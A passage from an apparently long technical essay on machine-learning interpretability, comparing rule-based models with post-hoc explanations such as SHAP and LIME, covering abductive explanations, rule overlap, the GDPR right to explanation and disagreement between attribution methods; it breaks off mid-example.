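Scientists sometimes want more than a description of the model. Oh and Jin argue that even if a network predicts a disease accurately, and an explanation faithfully shows which features it uses, scientists can't conclude from this that those features are part of how the disease works.

They argue that accuracy depends only on whether the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness only on whether the explanation matches the model. Neither compares the inner workings of the model with those of the disease. They give the example of a model that uses the way patients are positioned for an X-ray instead of signs of illness. If position and illness went together in every population that anyone can test, this model would make the same predictions as one that looks for real signs of illness, and testing more patients of the same sort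 could never tell them apart. Researchers would have to create a case where the predictions differ, for example by scanning sick and healthy people in exactly the same position, and they would need to suspect positioning to think of doing this.

Even a model that was right about every possible case could work differently from nature, because many mechanisms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. A perfectly faithful explanation would describe only the model's mechanism. Oh and Jin therefore accept post-hoc explanations as a source of hypotheses, but only alongside prior theory, evidence from better-understood systems or a way to test the hypothesis.

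The paper's limit on what post-hoc explanations can show applies equally to rules, so it doesn't support Rudin's side. A rule list states exactly how the model predicts, but "IF more than three prior offences THEN predict arrest" doesn't show that prior offences cause arrests. The refused applicant and the developer looking for faults are asking what the model did, so the argument doesn't affect them or favour either side on their questions.

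### Do people understand readable models better?

Even a faithful account of a model is of little use to people who can't follow it. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested whether people understand readable models better than opaque ones in two policy settings. One model predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other predicted which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that officials could decide where to send tax assessors.

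For each setting, the researchers recruited 168 people online who worked in education or property. Each person saw one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula, and one opaque model, a random forest with or without SHAP charts. Everyone also saw each variable's overall importance to the model. For each model, participants predicted its output for one student or house and named its most important variable. They then rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was.

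The study found no statistically significant difference between readable and opaque models on the two tasks, but participants rated the readable models as more confusing in both settings. The paper's discussion reports no difference on any of the four measures, but its results table contradicts this. Participants were worst at naming the most important variable when they had the decision tree. They often chose the variable at the top or bottom of the diagram, even though the instructions explained otherwise. In the housing task, 75 of the 88 people who saw the forest with SHAP named the same variable, while those who saw the tree split 30, 24 and 20 among three variables.

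These results weaken the assumption that people will understand a model because its form is simple. They don't show that the two kinds of model are equally easy to understand, since a study can miss a real difference. The tasks also favoured short summaries, because a person can name the most important variable from a bar chart without knowing how the model combines its inputs. The 0.5 and 0.5 in the loan example would be enough to pass such a test. None of the participants saw a rule list or a rule set.

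Bell and colleagues also suggest that opaque models may be both the most accurate and the easiest to understand. The best opaque and best readable models were within about one percentage point of each other in overall accuracy. For houses, though, the best opaque model had a clear lead when assessors could visit only a quarter of homes. Of the quarter it ranked highest, 85% were above the price threshold, compared with 78% for the best readable model. But that opaque model was XGBoost, another method that combines many trees, and no participant saw it. The random forest they did see scored 78%, the same as the decision tree.

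### What European law asks for

European law now gives some people a right to an explanation without requiring the model to be readable. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

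The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives a person in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision was made and why it came out as it did, so that the person can give their side and contest it. Even if the system is complex, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and easily understood form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

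The court suggested that, for profiling of this kind, it could be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company can work that out for an opaque model by rerunning the model with different inputs. SHAP values alone may not be enough, because values of 0.5 for income and 0.5 for savings don't tell the applicant whether changing only one of them would have changed the result. The words "actually applied" also create a risk for anyone who relies on an unfaithful surrogate.

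A readable model would make it easier to give the true reasons, but publishing the model wouldn't necessarily meet the standard, because hundreds of rules could be as hard for a customer to follow as a formula. A company also can't withhold information simply by calling its model a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

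### What legal experts made of SHAP

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether existing explanation methods meet the demands of the GDPR. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The experts played the part of a bank's legal adviser and judged explanations of a random forest that had refused two customers, one of them wrongly. All nine saw a SHAP chart for the whole model, and each also saw two of three explanations of the individual decision.

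The experts found the overall SHAP chart the least useful. It had no information about the particular customer, and one expert couldn't see how anyone could use it to argue that they deserved credit. Another suspected that it was misleading, because it seemed to imply that moving money from savings to a current account would improve the chance of a loan. The experts found SHAP charts for the individual decision somewhat more useful. The eight who saw them were split on whether a customer could use them to contest the refusal, but mostly thought them inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. Several would have preferred plain text.

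The study also included DiCE, which lists changes that would have led to approval, much as the court later suggested. A small majority of the six experts who saw it thought it would help a customer contest the decision, although most also thought an average customer would find it unclear. The researchers couldn't say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR.

With so few experts and an invented case, the study can identify problems but can't rank the methods reliably. It also didn't test a readable model, so it doesn't show whether one would have satisfied the experts. The method closest to a readable model was LORE, a post-hoc method that gives one rule for the decision and another for how to reverse it. Only four experts saw it, and one found it clearer than the other explanations while another called it "hardly helpful".

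## The case that rules need explaining too

Rudin's argument assumes that people who can read a model can also see why it made a particular decision. Joao Marques-Silva and several colleagues dispute this. In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) argue that explaining a decision by citing the rule that applied will often give too many reasons and sometimes too few. They still see good grounds for using rule models, partly because software can explain them quickly and exactly. But they think the explanation should come from that software, as it would for an opaque model, rather than from a person reading the rules.

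### What counts as a correct explanation

An abductive explanation is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the model's prediction, whatever the other facts are, and that contains nothing unnecessary. Suppose a model *f* makes the prediction *f*(*v*) for a case *v*. The inputs in a group *S* guarantee that prediction when, for every possible case *x*:

if *xᵢ* = *vᵢ* for every *i* in *S*, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*v*)

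An abductive explanation is a group of inputs whose values guarantee the model's prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. Removing any input from the group must break that guarantee. An anchor is looser, because the prediction only has to stay the same nearly every time.

An abductive explanation is minimal, meaning that no fact can be removed from it without losing the guarantee, but one decision may have several such explanations. The CORELS list for Broward County predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for a 30-year-old woman with one prior offence. "Aged 30 with one prior offence" guarantees that prediction, and so does "a woman with one prior offence". Both are exact and minimal, so even with a three-rule model somebody has to choose which one to give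 her, and only the second mentions her sex.

### Conditions that play no part

The bank's decision tree checks missed payments first, then income, then savings. Someone who has always paid on time but has a low income and low savings follows the path "no missed payment, income below 20,000, savings below 5,000" to a prediction of default. The first condition doesn't affect the prediction, because the tree would also predict default if this person had missed a payment. The abductive explanation is therefore only low income and low savings. The full path is too long, and it is also misleading because it lists a clean payment record among the reasons to expect default.

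In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) found the same fault in trees that other researchers had published as examples. In one tree for predicting reoffending, the path for a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes includes the lack of juvenile crimes, although age and prior offences alone guarantee the prediction. Another tree, for tic-tac-toe, came from a paper that Rudin co-wrote on finding the best small trees, and one of its paths has five conditions when two of them are enough to guarantee the prediction.

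For some policies, every possible tree has paths with unnecessary conditions. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. A tree has to test for the signs one after another, so someone with only the last sign gets a path of nine "no" answers and one "yes", although the "yes" alone guarantees refusal. Izza and colleagues prove that this happens regardless of the order of the tests or the number of signs. A set of ten one-condition rules would express the same policy without unnecessary conditions, so this limit applies to trees and not to rules in general.

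They also trained trees on dozens of public datasets. On average, 32% of the paths had at least one unnecessary condition in trees built with Interpretable AI (IAI), a program designed to produce readable trees, and 47% did in trees built with ITI, an older program. In one very deep ITI tree, a path had 40 conditions where five or six were enough.

Software can shorten a path by deleting its conditions one at a time. After each deletion, it checks whether the remaining conditions allow a path to a different outcome, and if so, it puts the condition back. For the IAI trees, which had at most six levels, this took less than half a second per tree.

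### Why rule lists are harder

A path in a tree always contains enough to guarantee the prediction. The rule that applies in a list may not, because it also depends on every earlier rule having failed. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give an example that, relabelled as a loan decision based on five yes-or-no facts, runs:

1. IF A AND C THEN approve
2. ELSE IF B AND D AND E THEN refuse
3. ELSE IF not A AND C THEN approve
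4. ELSE IF D AND E THEN refuse
5. ELSE IF not A AND not C THEN approve
6. ELSE IF E THEN refuse
7. ELSE approve

Suppose B, D and E are true of an applicant, while A and C are not. The applicant is refused a loan under rule 2, but "B, D and E" is not a correct explanation, because someone with all five facts would get the loan under rule 1. One abductive explanation is "D and E, but not C". It leaves out B because, without B, the applicant would still be refused under rule 4. Another is "B, D and E, but not A".

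Marques-Silva and Ignatiev suggest a method that people could follow by hand. It starts with the conditions of the rule that applied and adds, for each earlier rule with a different outcome, the first condition that the applicant failed. The resulting conditions always guarantee the prediction, but there are often more of them than needed. For lists from CN2, an older rule-learning program, about half of the conditions were unnecessary on average in the worst datasets.

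Doing better is hard in a precise sense. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, proved that finding an abductive explanation for a rule list is NP-hard. If some method could do it quickly for every list, the same method would solve a huge family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general solution. The best known of these is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether anything can meet a whole set of requirements at once. For example:

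- A or B
- not A, or C
- not B, or not C

Anyone can turn these requirements into a rule list that refuses whoever breaks one of them:

1. IF not A AND not B THEN refuse
2. ELSE IF A AND not C THEN refuse
3. ELSE IF B AND C THEN refuse
4. ELSE approve

If nobody could ever meet all the requirements, the list refuses everybody, and the abductive explanation for any one refusal is empty because nothing about the person matters. If somebody could meet them, the explanation for a refusal must contain at least one fact. So anyone who could quickly explain every list could also quickly solve every SAT problem. This problem is easy, since there are only eight combinations of facts to try and "A and C, but not B" meets the requirements. With 30 facts there are over a billion combinations.

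Trees are easier to explain because each path to "approve" is written out in full, so a program can check the paths one at a time. In a list, an applicant reaches the last line by failing every earlier rule, and a rule with several conditions can fail in several ways, so the possible combinations multiply with each rule. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva show that explaining an unordered rule set is also hard, even if its rules never conflict.

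The proof is about how the work can grow in the worst case, so it doesn't make a three-rule list hard to explain. Computers can also handle much longer lists in practice. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva used a SAT solver, a program built for such problems, on 360 lists with between 6 and 2,055 rules. Within half an hour per list, it found every abductive explanation for every case in the data, and most cases had only one.

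A person with 2,000 printed rules can find the rule that applied, but can't be expected to work out by hand which facts guaranteed the result. A refused applicant who wants to know what to change faces a similar problem. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev proved that even deciding whether any change would alter a rule list's prediction is NP-complete. Both people need software, as they would with an opaque model. With a rule list, the software's answer is provably correct about the model, whereas LIME and Anchors only estimate what an opaque model does.

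### Conflicting rules and redundant conditions

Rules in a set have no order, so they can contradict each other. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, use the term "negative overlap" for two rules that can both apply to the same case while predicting different outcomes. They illustrate it with four rules:

1. IF salary above 0 AND size not 140 AND age above 10 AND colour blue AND weight above 80 THEN predict 1
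2. IF salary above 0 AND size 140 THEN predict 1
3. IF salary above 0 AND weight above 90 THEN predict 1
4. IF size above 120 AND weight below 85 THEN predict 0

The example assumes that people have a salary if and only if they are at least 18. Rules 1 and 4 overlap, because both apply to someone with a salary, size 130, colour blue and weight 83. Rules 3 and 4 can't overlap, because nobody weighs both more than 90 and less than 85.

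Rule 1 also has two redundant conditions: removing either one would leave the predictions unchanged. "Age above 10" is redundant because anyone with a salary is at least 18. "Size not 140" is redundant because rule 2 already predicts 1 for everyone with a salary and size 140. A reader who knows the background fact can spot the first redundancy from rule 1 alone, but can spot the second only by comparing rule 1 with the other rules.

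Siala and colleagues prove that if a rule set has no negative overlap and no redundancy, the rule that applies is an abductive explanation. Without negative overlap, no other rule can contradict it, so its conditions guarantee the prediction. If one of those conditions were unnecessary for the guarantee, removing it would change no predictions, so it would be redundant. The proof covers conditions that fix an input to a single value, such as "colour blue". For a rule set like this, a person can explain a decision by pointing to the rule.

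### What common programs produce

Siala and colleagues then checked whether widely used programs learn rule sets of this kind. Among pairs of rules with different predictions, about 50% overlapped for Orange, a free data mining toolkit, and 99% for Boomer, a library that combines many rules to make accurate predictions. Neither program produced many redundant conditions.

The Boomer result is weak evidence about rules that people choose for readability, because Boomer is designed to use overlapping rules, and Siala and colleagues expected the result. The Orange result is more of a concern, but it counts pairs of rules, not people. "IF income above 60,000 THEN repay" and "IF missed a payment THEN default" overlap because somebody could fit both, even if hardly any applicants do. So a 50% overlap between rules doesn't mean that half of applicants get contradictory predictions.

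Trees had the opposite problem, with no overlap but many redundant conditions. The study compared scikit-learn, a popular package that builds a tree one split at a time, with IAI, which searches for the best tree overall. The percentages show the average share of conditions that were redundant in the affected trees:

| Program and type of prediction | Trees analysed | Trees with a condition that the rest of its path implies | Trees with a condition that other paths make unnecessary |
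|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, categories | 175 | 123 (7%) | 175 (33%) |
| IAI, categories | 177 | 82 (3%) | 135 (10%) |
| scikit-learn, quantities | 20 | 20 (18%) | 0 |
| IAI, quantities | 28 | 25 (15%) | 2 (about 0%) |

Searching for the best tree seems to reduce redundancy without removing it. However, IAI's trees for predicting categories averaged 17 paths, compared with 35 for scikit-learn's, which may account for some of the difference. In trees that predict quantities, two paths rarely give exactly the same number, so other paths seldom make a condition redundant.

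Rules from post-hoc methods can conflict too. Siala and colleagues repeated the original Anchors experiments, which used data on income, reoffending and loans, with four kinds of model for each. They compared the anchors for many individual predictions and found that between 0.25% and 9.38% of the pairs of anchors with different predictions overlapped. When two such anchors fit the same case, at least one is wrong there, because the model can make only one of the predictions. These conflicts are consistent with the method, since Anchors allows some errors.

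The rates are far below Orange's 50%, but this doesn't make anchors more trustworthy than a rule model. Longer rules fit fewer cases, so they are less likely to collide. The longest anchors had 12 to 17 conditions, while the longest rule in an Orange set had about three on average.

### How far the objection goes

Trees avoid the most serious problem, because exactly one path fits each case and that path always guarantees the prediction. But a path can still contain unnecessary conditions, and how much they matter depends on the reader. Izza and colleagues conclude that trees are not interpretable, but only "as long as" interpretability means having short explanations. A path with an unnecessary condition still accurately records what the tree tested, which may be exactly what an auditor wants. Such a condition could do more harm to a refused applicant, who might spend months changing something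 that makes no difference.

The problem is also smaller for short models. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva left out programs whose lists had only a couple of rules, because such lists were of no interest for their tests. Rudin recommends lists of this kind. All three rules in the CORELS list predict arrest, so an earlier rule can never contradict a later one, and each rule is an abductive explanation of the arrests it predicts. Explaining "no arrest" takes more work because that line has no conditions, but with only three rules a person can do it.

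By the same reasoning, some long models have no negative overlap. Rudin gives the example of a lender with hundreds of rules for refusing a loan. If the lender approves everyone else, these rules have no negative overlap, although a rule may still contain unnecessary conditions.

When a rule set has conflicts, its builder can remove some of the rules. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations*, tested this on CFIRE, a method that turns attributions for individual predictions into a global set of rules. They used 700 small neural networks trained on 14 tasks and applied three attribution methods to each, which gave 2,100 rule sets. They called a case ambiguous if rules for different outcomes applied to it. Unlike the count of overlapping pairs, the share of ambiguous cases shows how often readers would meet a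 conflict in real data. The average share ranged from 2% to 88%, depending on the task and the attribution method.

When several rules apply, CFIRE uses the one that was most accurate on the data used to extract the rules. Müller and colleagues counted how often each rule was chosen this way and removed the least-chosen rules, stopping before accuracy fell by more than 5%. Ambiguity fell by 32% to 47% on average, depending on the attribution method, and the number of rules fell by 31% to 45%. The remaining rules matched the networks almost as well as before, losing under 2% on average on F1, a standard accuracy measure. Removing only the rules that were never chosen reduced ambiguity by 5% to 21%.

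These rules are surrogates for neural networks, so the study doesn't show how well pruning would work on rules learned directly from data. The results also varied widely between rule sets. On one task, AutoUniv, 30% to 50% of cases were still ambiguous after pruning. The networks were right only 41% of the time on that task, and Müller and colleagues suggest that some tasks produce rules that inherently overlap.

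## How far post-hoc explanations depend on the analyst's choices

Unlike exact explanations of rule models, attributions for opaque models come with no proof that they are correct. Two competent analysts can name different variables as the most important to the same prediction. They may have answered different questions without noticing, in which case both can be right. Critics cite such disagreements when they call the interpretation of opaque models subjective.

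### What the analyst has to choose

Someone who wants to explain a refused loan with LIME, SHAP or a similar method has to settle several things first:

- which method to use
- the baseline, meaning the case or cases to compare the applicant with
- for LIME, how wide a neighbourhood around the applicant to consider
- how many samples to draw, and with which random seed
- whether to enter a variable such as age in years or in bands
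- how many variables to show

Some of these choices can change the explanation, even if they look like technical details. Suppose a network approves only applicants who earn at least 20,000, and an analyst uses LIME to explain the approval of someone who earns 30,000. If LIME's neighbourhood covers only incomes between 28,000 and 32,000, the network approves every variant and income gets a weight of zero. If the neighbourhood reaches down to 10,000, income gets a large weight. The number of variables in the explanation also matters, because an applicant who sees four learns nothing about the fifth. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that LIME's user has to set this number in advance.

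### One refusal, two baselines

The effect of the choice of baseline is easiest to see in the earlier model that refuses a loan if A (low income) and B (low savings) are both true, as they are for the applicant. Each baseline is written as (A,B), with 1 for true and 0 for false. The baseline (0,0) is someone with neither problem, while (0,1) is someone with a good income but low savings. The bank would approve both, so in each case SHAP explains the same change in the model's output, from 0 (approve) to 1 (refuse).

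As before, SHAP switches the facts one at a time and averages over both orders:

| Order | Credit to A and B, baseline (0,0) | Credit to A and B, baseline (0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| B first | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Average | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |

With the second baseline, B gets no credit because the applicant and the comparison person both have low savings. A baseline of (1,0) would instead give B all the credit.

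Each of these answers is correct for the comparison it makes. The first explains why the bank refused this applicant rather than someone with neither problem, and the second explains why it refused this applicant rather than someone with equally low savings. Anyone who knows which comparison to make will get the same numbers. But if a chart shows "income: 1, savings: 0" without naming the comparison, a reader could conclude that savings never matter.

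### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, of whom 21 (84%) had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all of them thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They considered explanations to disagree when the top variables, their order or their direction differed.

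The researchers turned this into six measures. Four compare the top *k* variables in two explanations:

- feature agreement: the share of variables that appear in both
- rank agreement: the share that also have the same position
- sign agreement: the share that also push the prediction the same way
- signed rank agreement: the share that match in both position and direction

The other two measures compare how the explanations order any set of variables the user chooses. Rank correlation compares the orderings as a whole, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both explanations put in the same order. If one explanation ranks income first, savings second and age third, and another ranks savings first, income second and age third, their feature agreement is 3/3 because they list the same variables, but their rank agreement is 1/3 because only age has the same rank in both.

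The experiments compared six explanation methods on eight models, using COMPAS records, German credit records, news articles and photographs. The methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP and four that use the gradient, which is how steeply the model's output changes as an input changes. Tree-based models have no usable gradient, so the researchers used only LIME and Kernel SHAP on them. The methods often disagreed, but the amount of disagreement varied. For the news classifier, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when scoring whole patches of the image, while the correlation between two gradient methods that scored single pixels was 0.001.

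A separate survey asked 25 people how they dealt with disagreements between explanations. Fourteen had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of those used personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method or the most recent paper, and five had no way to resolve the conflict. The 86% that the paper reports combines these two groups, so it represents 12 people. The other two suggested measuring fidelity or something similar.

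Participants also chose between conflicting explanations of a COMPAS prediction, and about a third of the reasons they gave were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing this way is subjective and defeats one purpose of explaining a model, because someone who keeps the explanation they expected is unlikely to discover that the model is doing something unexpected.

### Different methods, different questions

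In the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the case. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline to the case, consistently agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. But the plain gradient consistently disagreed with Integrated Gradients.

The gradient and Integrated Gradients calculate different things, so they can give different values and both be correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of a model with one input, *x*, and the output 1 − e^(−5*x*), which rises steeply at first and then levels off. At *x* = 1, the gradient is 0.034, so a small further increase in *x* would hardly change the output. With a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output, 0.993, to *x*.

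Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace disagreement between explanations to how methods treat interactions and correlated variables. For example, suppose a model includes the term 3 × *X*₁ × *X*₂, where *X*₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. A method that measures the effect of *X*₁ by itself averages over *X*₂, so the effects cancel and *X*₁ gets zero. A method that measures what *X*₁ adds once the other variables are known gives it the full 3*X*₁*X*₂. If the analyst splits the data by *X*₂, both methods give 3*X*₁ in one half and −3*X*₁ in the other. GRANITE searches for such splits automatically. Its definition of disagreement covers only these two sources, so the paper can't show that they account for all the disagreement found in practice.

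Random sampling also makes explanations vary, and this variation is easy to mistake for an effect of the analyst's choices. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest on census records, kept it fixed, and replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. For 120 people, Patel compared the resulting change in the attribution for age with the change from rerunning the explanation method with a new seed. With Kernel SHAP, banding had a larger effect than rerunning in all six banding schemes. With LIME, it did in only two, so an analyst who skipped the reruns could have attributed mostly random variation to the banding.

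Depending on how age was banded, between 45% and 94% of people got a markedly different SHAP value for age even though their predicted class stayed the same. However, the order of the variables hardly changed, and the top three were the same for a typical person. Banding also changes the age that the forest receives, so part of the change in SHAP values is a correct response to a different input.

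If methods can disagree for good reasons, agreement between them might be a sign that an explanation is sound. *XALIGN* (2026) takes this view, while accepting that agreement doesn't prove an explanation right. It found that TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME showed similar patterns for several variables in the German credit data, such as the length and size of the loan. This is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent methods, because TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP both calculate Shapley values.

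### Similar models, different explanations

Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for a case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of these comparisons, at least one of the top three variables was different, and in 8.0% all three were. On census data, sex was sometimes among the top three for a logistic regression but not for XGBoost, so an auditor could raise a concern about one model and not the other. Each explanation may be right about its own model, in which case the analyst's choice of model is what matters.

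Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when variables are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete. Suppose income and debt carry nearly the same information. Training can then produce two about equally accurate models, one that relies more on income and one that relies more on debt. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and debt first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two variables tied, which makes it incomplete.

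Retraining a model with a new random seed can change how SHAP values rank its variables. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their remedy is to average SHAP values over 25 or more models, which gives stable results but reports ties between interchangeable variables. Their core proof doesn't assume that the models are opaque.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

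Even analysts who agree on the model, the method and the baseline may draw the wrong conclusion from the result. Suppose a network uses only income to estimate an applicant's chance of approval, and the baseline is someone who earns 10,000. Compare two versions of the network:

| Income | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 25,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 30,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 35,000 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

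For an applicant who earns 30,000, SHAP must give income an attribution of 0.4 in both networks, because the attributions must sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. But a pay rise would help the applicant under the first network and hurt them under the second.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution value, some model has both. A person who sees only the attribution therefore has no guarantee of predicting the effect of changing the variable better than by random guessing.

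The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. Completeness is the adding-up property in the example above. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects, each variable gets what its own effect would get alone. (Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe the theorem as showing that these properties can't coexist.) The theorem also assumes that the variable can take a continuous range of values, that the baseline includes values outside the range the person is asking about, and that the model could have almost any shape there. Neural networks are flexible enough to meet the last condition, but linear models are not.

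A worst-case proof does not show whether attributions work for the models people train in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a variable would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted about as well as random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

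Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extend the doubt to other kinds of explanation. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models down to a less complex set. If a decision tree can be arbitrarily complicated, neither SHAP nor Anchors is informative about it, so writing the explanation as a rule, as Anchors does, doesn't solve the problem. Both become informative if the reader knows the tree is shallow. For some methods, it also helps if the provider guarantees that the explanation holds for all similar cases.

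Two analysts who use SHAP with identical settings will get the same attributions, apart from sampling noise, so these theorems don't show that attributions are subjective. But neither analyst will know from the attributions whether a pay rise would help. They can find out by running the model again with a higher income. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach of defining the task and then querying the model directly, though it can take many runs. In one of their examples, detecting with over 90% sensitivity whether a model responds to small changes in ten variables takes about 20,000.

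### Does the choice of baseline affect decisions?

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether such choices matter to people who use explanations. They compared eight versions of Shapley values that differed in how they filled in inputs treated as unknown, for instance with zeros, averages or values from similar cases. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on credit, fraud, income and maternal health. In each review, they saw the model's score and decided whether the case was a risk. Most reviews also included a chart of the four largest attributions and short written reasons, always in the same layout, while the rest had no explanation, for comparison.

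No version of the explanation reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident. The odds of a higher confidence rating were 58% greater with the version that used values from similar cases than with no explanation. The odds that people called an explanation clear were 52% above average for a version that drew each missing input independently, and 43% below average for the one that used zeros. Standard technical scores for explanations, such as how much the model's certainty falls when the top variables are removed, did not predict which explanations people would find clear.

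The paper warns of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Accuracy did not reliably rise or fall, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Still, an analyst's choice of baseline can change how sure a reviewer feels, and the reviewer may never know that the analyst made a choice.

### How much of the disagreement is subjective?

Organisations can remove some of this freedom by fixing their conventions in advance. A bank could decide to compare every refused applicant with the average approved applicant, and publish that rule along with the method, settings and seed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices, and argues that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share assumptions. A fixed convention stops analysts from trying several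 baselines and keeping the result they like, but it may not suit the applicant's question. Several studies cited by Günther and colleagues show that people can also design explanations to mislead.

Experiments can rule out some methods regardless of the analyst's preferences. In a test by Adebayo and colleagues, which the same survey describes, researchers replace a network's learned settings with random numbers. If an explanation barely changes, it can't be describing what the network learned. Two methods for explaining image classifiers, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed this test. In another test, researchers train a model to rely on a planted shortcut, such as a particular word, and check whether the method finds it. Passing these tests doesn't prove that a method is right, and different measures of faithfulness often rank methods differently, so the analyst still has to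 choose among the remaining methods.

No study has measured how much of the disagreement between explanation methods is subjective. In the experiments by Krishna and colleagues, though, most of the disagreement probably came from differences in what the methods calculate. They drew enough samples to keep random noise low, compared methods only on the same model, and found that methods with similar formulas tended to agree. Much of the apparent subjectivity therefore comes from leaving the question unstated, and it disappears once someone specifies what to compare the applicant with or which change to consider.

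The analyst still has to judge which question to ask, and a bank and a refused applicant may reasonably want different ones. The analyst also has to choose settings that don't correspond to any question a person would ask. For example, an applicant can say whom they want to be compared with, but is unlikely to have a view on the width of LIME's neighbourhood.

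## How far a rule model depends on its builder's choices

Someone who reads a rule model doesn't have to choose a baseline or neighbourhood to explain its decisions, because the rules themselves determine them. But another competent builder could have got different rules from the same data. The builder of an opaque model also has to choose the variables, how much weight to give each error and often a random seed, so using rules doesn't simply move subjectivity from interpretation to construction. Rules also add a few choices, such as where to cut incomes into ranges.

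### What the builder has to choose

A rule can use only recorded facts. The public records used to build the CORELS list don't include answers to COMPAS's questions about work, education and drug use, so no rule learned from them could use a person's job. The builder also decides which recorded facts to leave out, such as race.

Most programs that search for the best rules accept only yes-or-no facts, so the builder first has to cut numbers into ranges. The census data on incomes allow 27,237 yes-or-no tests if the builder cuts between every pair of neighbouring values, but builders often keep only a few cut points for each variable. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *ArborEnum*, tested what this leaves out. On eight datasets, their program began with no cut points of its own and gradually added more, counting the good trees it could find at each stage. Coarse cuts missed many good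 trees and sometimes important variables. They also missed many of the people for whom good trees give different predictions, and the number of such people took longer to settle than the list of important variables. A builder who uses a few coarse ranges may therefore underestimate how much choice the data allow.

The penalty on length, λ, determines which rules are worth adding. At the λ of 0.005 used with CORELS, an extra rule has to lower the error rate by at least half a percentage point. Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, mostly used 0.1, which raises the threshold to ten points. A rule that corrects 3% of all predictions is worth including at the first setting but not at the second.

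Their score also weights false alarms and missed cases equally. This is a common default, but it is still a decision about how much each kind of mistake matters. According to Ciaperoni and colleagues, an earlier method for rule sets ignored false alarms.

The model also depends on which rules the program is given and how it searches them. In most of their experiments, Ciaperoni's team gave the program only the 50 candidate rules that covered the most records, which excluded rules for small groups. Even with the same candidates, one program can miss good models that another finds. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) compared their program, PRAXIS, with RESPLIT, an earlier approximate method. On two large datasets, PRAXIS found more than a million trees that scored better than RESPLIT's best.

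Finally, chance can affect the rules. JRip sets aside a random third of the data to prune each rule, so a new seed gives it different cases to learn from.

### Two equally accurate rules

Suppose a bank has records of 100 past applicants and considers two models with one rule each:

- Payment rule: IF missed a payment THEN default, ELSE repay
- Savings rule: IF savings below 5,000 THEN default, ELSE repay

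The models agree on 94 applicants and are right about 81 of them. They disagree on the other six:

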